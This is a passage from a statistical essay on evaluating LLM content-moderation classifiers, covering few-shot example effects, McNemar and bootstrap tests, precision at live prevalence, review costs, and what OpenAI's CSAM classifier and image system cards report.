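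For 16 and 22 catches out of 24, the 95% intervals are 0.47–0.82 and 0.74–0.98. McNemar's test also requires the number of the original 16 that Gemma 4 lost, which the totals do not show. It missed only two posts with examples, so it can have lost at most two:

| Posts lost | Posts gained | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

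Whether the improvement is significant depends on one or two posts and on which version of the test is used. Publishing the verdict on each post would let readers quickly settle the question about the posts.

The evidence for more false positives is much stronger than for higher recall. Gemma 4 flagged 22 of the 964 safe posts with the policy and 48 with examples, calculated from precision and the flagging rate. Even if the two groups had no posts in common, so that 22 verdicts improved and 48 got worse, p would be about 0.003. The observed recall gain is nine times as large in percentage points, but it is based on 24 posts instead of 964.

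The evidence about recall is clearer for the nearly 350 unsafe posts that resemble known violations, where recall rose from 88% without the examples to 98% with them. Gemma 4 missed only about seven of these posts with the examples, so it can have lost at most that many that it caught without them. The p-value is therefore below 0.0001 however much the two sets of missed posts overlap.

Totals are also enough to test the effect of Sun and Zhang's retrieved notes. With the notes, the classifier caught about 923 of 934 violating items, up from about 894, and p is below 0.0001 even with the least favourable overlap between the two sets of caught items. It also flagged about 40 of 566 benign items, up from about 36. If all the original 36 were still among the 40, p would be 0.13, and with any other overlap it would be higher. The study therefore provides strong evidence that retrieval raised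 recall but no clear evidence that it raised the false-positive rate.

### Why one set of examples is not enough

McNemar's test compares two particular prompts. If one of them contains eight randomly chosen examples, a significant result shows that those eight changed the verdicts, but another eight might not. A builder who wants to generalize about the effect of examples has to treat the example sets as a sample, just like the posts.

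Suppose recall with examples averages 85%, and its true value varies between sets with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 300 violating posts, the choice of posts contributes a standard error of 2.1 points. The total for a single set is

√(2.1² + 4²) = 4.5 points

An interval based on the posts alone would be ±4 points, but one that also accounts for variation between example sets is about ±9. Averaging over ten sets reduces the standard error to √(2.1² + 4²/10), or about 2.45 points. With a single set, the standard error can't fall below 4 points, however many posts are labelled.

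Running the same prompt several times does not solve this, because it measures only the randomness in how the model picks its words, and at a temperature of zero there is almost none. Sun and Zhang ran each prompt three times and reported an accuracy of 82.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. As they point out, that deviation measures stability on a fixed test set. The standard error from having only 1,500 items is about 1 point, ten times as large.

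*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites a similar estimate by Messing that ordinary standard errors are 40–60% too small when they leave out variation in the wording of prompts and in the models that grade the answers. In the example with one set, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 4.5, which is 53% too small.

### Resampling posts and example sets together

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) uses one to test how the number of examples affects the sorting of 200 news items by topic, but it resamples only the items. Its intervals therefore leave out the variation between example sets. To include both, the builder needs a verdict on every item from every set, and then does the following:

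1. Draw ten example sets at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 300 violating posts from the 300 in the same way, and do likewise for the ordinary benign posts and the near-misses.
3. Calculate recall on the drawn posts for each drawn set, and average over the sets.
4. Subtract the zero-shot recall on the same drawn posts. Do the same for both false-positive rates.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

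The builder can also resample only the posts, or only the example sets, and compare the widths of the intervals to see which adds more uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares people and language models on detective cases, does this with its participants, questions and repeated runs. The builder can then decide whether to spend the next week labelling forum posts or running more example sets.

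Some posts are closely related, such as thirty versions of one spam advertisement. Resampling them individually treats them as thirty independent pieces of evidence. Test sentences built from shared templates pose a similar problem, which *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) handles by drawing templates first and then items within each template. The forum could likewise draw spam campaigns first and then posts within each campaign.

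That paper also warns that its intervals are based on only three or four templates. The same caution applies to intervals based on only a few example sets. With three sets, a bootstrap underestimates the standard error due to the choice of sets by about 18% on average, and with ten by about 5%.

Choosing examples by similarity involves no random draw, since a given post always gets the same neighbours from the same pool. But the pool is a sample of the posts that people could have labelled, so the builder can randomly draw several smaller pools from it, repeat the test with each, and resample these pools instead of the example sets.

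If the forum intends to use one particular set permanently, it can test that set alone and resample only the posts, but the result then applies only to that set. If it picks the best of the ten sets, it needs to test that set again on new posts, because its score in the first test is probably inflated by chance. For example, if the sets were equally good and their measured recalls differed by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the ten would still appear about 2.3 points better than average.

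### Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate

A significant rise in recall may still be no more than a lower threshold would have achieved. When the classifier returns scores, the builder can check this directly by choosing a false-positive rate, setting each prompt's threshold to produce it on the ordinary benign posts, and comparing recall. The table shows an invented result for the forum:

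| Prompt | Threshold | Ordinary benign flagged (of 1,500) | Violating caught (of 300) | Near-misses flagged (of 500) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No examples | 0 | 30 | 210 | 60 |
| With examples | 0 | 75 | 258 | 125 |
| No examples | −0.8 | 75 | 246 | 95 |

At the default threshold, the classifier seems to catch 48 more violating posts with the examples than without them. Lowering the zero-shot threshold to −0.8 catches 36 more, with the same number of false positives on ordinary posts as the few-shot prompt, so only the remaining 12 are a gain in discrimination. If the few-shot prompt caught 20 posts that the lowered threshold missed, and missed 8 that it caught, the mid-p value is 0.02, so the improvement is probably real.

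However, the classifier flags 30 more near-misses with examples than the zero-shot prompt does at its lower threshold. The examples helped it separate violating posts from ordinary ones, but made it more likely to mistake harmless jokes for threats. A forum with many such jokes might be better off using the zero-shot prompt at the lower threshold.

Before seeing the results, the builder should choose a false-positive rate that the forum can tolerate. The thresholds are also estimates, since they depend on which benign posts are in the test. The p-value of 0.02 doesn't account for this uncertainty, so the bootstrap should recalculate both thresholds in each of its 10,000 rounds.

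### What the verdicts show without scores

When the model returns only a label, the builder has one operating point for the prompt with examples and one for the prompt without, and can't adjust either. If adding the examples raises recall and lowers the false-positive rate, discrimination has improved, and if the reverse happens, it has worsened. Often both rates rise, which is harder to interpret.

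Precision can sometimes show whether the examples did more than lower the classifier's threshold. For any sensible classifier, lowering the threshold adds flags that are less reliable than the existing ones, so precision on a given test set falls. If recall and precision both rise after the builder adds examples, the examples did more than lower the threshold. A lower threshold should also leave a smaller share of violating posts among those not flagged. If that share rises instead, the examples have made the classifier worse at telling violating posts from others.

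Often neither happens. Gemma 4's precision on the Bluesky near-misses and violations fell from 75% to 70%, while the share of violating posts among the unflagged ones also fell. The builder then has to make an assumption about the score distributions, such as the equal spreads behind the formula for d′. It is possible to calculate how wrong that assumption would have to be for a moved threshold to explain everything:

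slope = [z(R₂) − z(R₁)] / [z(F₂) − z(F₁)]

R₁ and F₁ are the rates before the change, and R₂ and F₂ are the rates after it. The slope is 1 when benign and violating scores have equal spreads. For Gemma 4, the two operating points lie on one curve only if the slope is about 4, which would require benign scores to vary about four times as much as violating ones. That seems implausible, since Cacioli measured slopes of 0.54 to 0.84 on factual questions. It is more likely that discrimination improved.

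For GPT-5.6 Terra on the same posts, the slope is only about 1.6. Rounding in the published rates and the limited number of posts could account for much of the difference from 1, so a shift in threshold might explain nearly all of the model's change.

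## Reporting the change in terms of live traffic

Examples can produce a real improvement on a test set and still be a bad bargain on a live platform, where violations are much rarer. In the earlier worked comparison, adding examples raised recall from 80% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The table shows what these rates mean at different levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision, zero-shot | Precision, few-shot | F1, zero-shot | F1, few-shot |
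|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 95% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 81% | 61% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 45% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A builder testing on a balanced set would conclude that the examples helped, while a builder testing the same classifier, with the same two error rates, on a random sample of posts at 1% prevalence would conclude that they did harm. Accuracy also moves in opposite directions, rising by four points on the balanced set and falling from 98.8% to 96.9% at 1% prevalence.

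The two prompts have the same F1 when the odds of a violation, π / (1 − π), equal

(R₁F₂ − R₂F₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

where R₁ and F₁ are the zero-shot rates and R₂ and F₂ the few-shot ones. Here the odds are 0.15, which is a prevalence of 13%. Above that the few-shot prompt has the higher F1, and below it the zero-shot prompt does.

The conversion assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on live posts as in the test. They may differ if the test's builder picked unusually difficult benign posts or unusually blatant violations.

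### What an extra catch costs

At a prevalence of 1%, a million posts include 10,000 violations. Without examples, the classifier catches 8,000 of them and flags 9,900 benign posts. With examples, it catches 9,000 and flags 29,700 benign posts. Adding examples catches 1,000 more violations but also flags 19,800 more benign posts, so only 4.8% of the extra flags are correct. This is hard to see from the overall precision of 23%, which also counts the flags the classifier would have raised without examples.

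The change is worthwhile if 1,000 misses do more harm than 19,800 false positives. In general, it is worthwhile when

harm of a miss / harm of a false positive > (1 − π)(F₂ − F₁) / [π(R₂ − R₁)]

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, here 19.8. It would be 3.8 at a prevalence of 5% and about 200 at 0.1%. On the balanced test set it is 0.2, so the examples would be worth adding even if a false positive did four times as much harm as a miss.

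If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, the ratio compares a violation left in place with an innocent post deleted. Many people would accept twenty wrongful deletions to remove one credible threat of violence, but few would accept that many to remove one advertisement for a cheat. A platform whose policy covers both may need a separate threshold for each.

If people check every flag before the platform acts, a false positive mostly wastes a reviewer's time. Correct flags need reviewing too, so each extra violation takes 20.8 reviews to find. If each review took 30 seconds and cost 25 cents (invented figures), reviewing the extra flags would take 173 hours and cost $5,200, or $5.20 per extra violation found.

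Reviewers also make mistakes. If they uphold 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, the platform removes 950 more violations and 396 more innocent posts. Each extra violation removed then takes about 22 reviews and results in 0.4 wrongful removals, compared with 20 wrongful removals when nobody reviews the flags.

These calculations assume that the platform has enough reviewers to check every flag. Suppose the team can check 20,000 flags per million posts. Without examples, there are 17,900 flags, so it can check them all and find 8,000 violations. With examples, there are 38,700 flags. If the team checks them in random order, it gets through about half and finds 4,650 violations. Checking the highest-scoring flags first would raise that to about 8,200 by the equal-spread formula, but this amounts to raising the threshold again.

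A platform can also measure the break-even ratio without knowing its prevalence or recall. It runs both prompts on the same live posts, draws a random sample of the posts that only the few-shot prompt flags, and has people label them. If 24 of 500 sampled posts are violating, there are 476 false positives for 24 catches, a ratio of 19.8 (95% interval about 13 to 30). If the examples also remove some flags, the platform has to sample and label those posts too, then subtract the violating ones from the catches and the rest from the false positives.

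### What to put in the report

Readers need enough information to redo these calculations for their own traffic and to judge whether the examples caused the change. The next table describes an invented test by the gaming forum and explains why each item is included.

| Item | The forum's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 violating posts and 3,000 ordinary benign ones (14% violating), plus 500 near-misses | Precision and F1 depend on this mix |
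| Live prevalence | 1%, from 100 violations in 10,000 random posts (95% interval 0.8–1.2%) | It converts the rates into workload |
| Model and policy | Exact model version, temperature 0, full policy text | An update to either can move the scores |
| Threshold | 0 for both prompts, the default | Some or all of the change may come from the threshold |
| Examples | 4 violating and 4 benign, printed in the order used | The label mix and the order can shift every score |
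| Source of examples | Posts from June, labelled by two moderators, with no copies in the test set | Overlap inflates results, and wrong labels can spread |
| Selection method | One random set, drawn before the test and used for every post | Similar examples give each post its own offset |

The results belong in a second table, with counts beside the percentages:

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Change |
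|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts caught | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 | +50 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 80% (76–83%) | 90% (87–92%) | +10 points (7–13) |
| Ordinary benign posts flagged | 30 of 3,000 | 90 of 3,000 | +60 |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 3.0% (2.4–3.7%) | +2.0 points (1.5–2.5) |
| Near-misses flagged | 40 of 500 | 95 of 500 | +55 |
| Cheating posts caught | 264 of 300 | 279 of 300 | +15 |
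| Threats caught | 136 of 200 | 171 of 200 | +35 |
| Recall across ten random sets | – | 84–93% | – |
| False-positive rate across ten random sets | – | 1.9–4.6% | – |
| Violations caught per million live posts | 8,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 |
| Benign posts flagged per million live posts | 9,900 | 29,700 | +19,800 |
| Precision on live traffic | 45% | 23% | −22 points |

The breakdown by category would change the forum's decision. Recall rises by 17.5 points on threats and only 5 on cheating, so most of the benefit is in the category where a miss does the most harm. The forum could add examples only for threats and use a separate prompt for cheating, which might avoid many of the new false positives. Near-misses should have their own row because the classifier now flags 19% of them and is likely to flag the players who write them repeatedly.

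The report should also give the range of false-positive rates across example sets. A reader who draws eight examples from a different pool probably won't get a rate of exactly 3%, and their rate may fall outside that range.

### Two reports from OpenAI

The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers several of these items for a trained image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how developers built and tested a model and where it works badly. OpenAI developed the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which gave OpenAI access to data from past cases. The classifier doesn't use few-shot prompting, but its developers faced the same problem of describing performance on rare violations.

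The card reports tests on held-out images separately from an evaluation on user uploads. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a held-out set. ROOST, which develops free safety software, points out that organisations need this information to set thresholds and plan reviewer numbers. If a classifier had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of its flags would be correct on a balanced test set, but fewer than 1% would be correct on uploads of which one in 10,000 was abusive.

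OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user uploads. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports estimates that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. The last figure follows from the other two, because finding the same number of images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

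This comparison is useful because it holds the number of catches constant. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced catches as well as flags, so the new classifier must be better at distinguishing abusive images from others. However, a platform can't estimate its review workload from a relative figure. Precision that doubles could go from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, and reviewers would need to check twenty times as many images for each abusive one found at 4% as at 80%.

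Early users of the classifier reported results that are hard to compare. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the platform's rules for banning users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one category.

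The first two figures would not show that the classifier worked better at fal even if they measured the same thing. A classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate on two platforms would have 72% precision on one and 25% on the other if the odds of an image being abusive were about eight times higher on the first. A platform that reports precision should therefore also report the prevalence of abuse, or at least the share of all items that it flags.

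Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed 38.7% of them, 2.5 to 4 times the share it missed in the other groups. If such images made up a tenth of a test set and recall on the rest was 87%, overall recall would be about 84%, and that figure alone would not reveal the gap.

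The card also has a section on how OpenAI selected the version it launched. Any report on a few-shot classifier needs a similar section if the builder chose among several prompts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* instead reports results on prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce prohibited images. It measures how often an unsafe image got past the safeguards around an image generator. The share fell from 1.64% with the previous version to 1.09% with the larger of two new models. The card gives results for each policy area, marks the differences that are statistically significant under McNemar's test, and states that the numbers do not represent production traffic.

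Since every prompt was an attempt to break the rules, the test cannot measure false positives on ordinary requests. A system that refused to generate any images would have a perfect score for unsafe images shown. The percentages also make some changes look bigger than they are. For extremism, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.56% to zero, which is consistent with one image in a test of 39 prompts getting through before the change and none afterwards. According to the card, none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

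The card reports that a separate monitor, which blocks images with dangerous biological information, has recall and precision "comparable" to those of similar text-based systems, but it gives neither number. The precision comparison means little unless dangerous items were equally common in both tests.

### What a single score leaves out

If a paper reports only F1, readers can't tell how many posts the classifier would wrongly flag in live traffic. When Zhang and colleagues mixed three kinds of harm in one task, Llama's best F1 with random examples was 0.918, on a test set that was 36% harmful. That score could mean a recall of 85% with no false positives, or a recall of 100% with a false-positive rate of 10%. On a million posts, of which 1% are harmful, the first classifier would wrongly flag none and the second would wrongly flag about 100,000.

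If a paper also gives recall and the share of violating items in its test set, a reader can work out the rest:

precision = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

In the second formula, π is the prevalence in the test set, not on the live platform. Rounding makes the results of these formulas less precise. For example, an F1 of 0.93 and a recall of exactly 90% on a balanced set are compatible with any false-positive rate between 2.5% and 4.6%. At 1% prevalence, that is 25,000 to 45,000 benign posts wrongly flagged per million posts. Publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives avoids this problem.

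Accuracy can be just as misleading. In Sun and Zhang's moderation test, retrieved guidance notes raised the headline accuracy by 35 percentage points, but recall by only 3.1 points and the false-positive rate by 0.7 points. On a million items with 1% prevalence, the notes would catch about 310 more violations and flag about 6,900 more benign items, a break-even ratio of 22. With or without the notes, 96% of flags were correct on the test set, but about one in eight would be correct on such traffic.

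Sun and Zhang warn that their test set does not match live traffic. Some of the risky items are adversarial variants, and the benign items may be harder than ordinary requests. If they are harder, the false-positive rate would be lower in live traffic than on the test set.

Small differences in the false positive rate still matter because the live system processes about 12 billion tokens a day. That would be about 3.6 million requests if each used as many tokens as the prompts with retrieved notes. If nearly all the requests were benign and the increase of 0.7 percentage points was real, the notes would add about 25,000 false positives a day.

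### Standards and independent checks

Developers report such results unevenly. ROOST, for example, describes child-safety classifiers as widely deployed but lacking standardised documentation, and calls OpenAI's model card the first for a CSAM classifier. ROOST's own review software, Coop, includes a model card for every outside classifier it supports, even if the developer has left the fields empty. Rodriguez and colleagues hope that shared results will help the field agree on standardised metrics, but note that developers fear criticism or legal liability if they publish their failures. A company that reports low recall for one group can also look worse than a competitor that reports nothing.

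Social media platforms may soon get more specific guidance from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had early, confidential access to Meta's new LLM-based moderation system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board invited public comments for a report that will advise all companies using such systems. It asked how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how users should be able to appeal, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board had already called for independent oversight and for data that would allow accurate assessments of performance.

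These questions do not specify which error rates a platform should publish. Appeals alone would be a poor basis for an audit, because they mostly come from people whose posts the platform removed. An auditor could use them to find false positives, but only among users who appeal, and would learn almost nothing about violations the classifier missed.

To estimate recall, an auditor has to examine posts that the classifier did not flag. In the worked example, when the prompt includes few-shot examples, only about one in 960 of those posts is violating, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. If the platform shares the classifier's scores, the auditor can sample more heavily from posts just below the threshold, where misses are more common, and weight the results to represent all unflagged posts. An auditor who receives only the labels must read far more posts to get an equally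 precise estimate.
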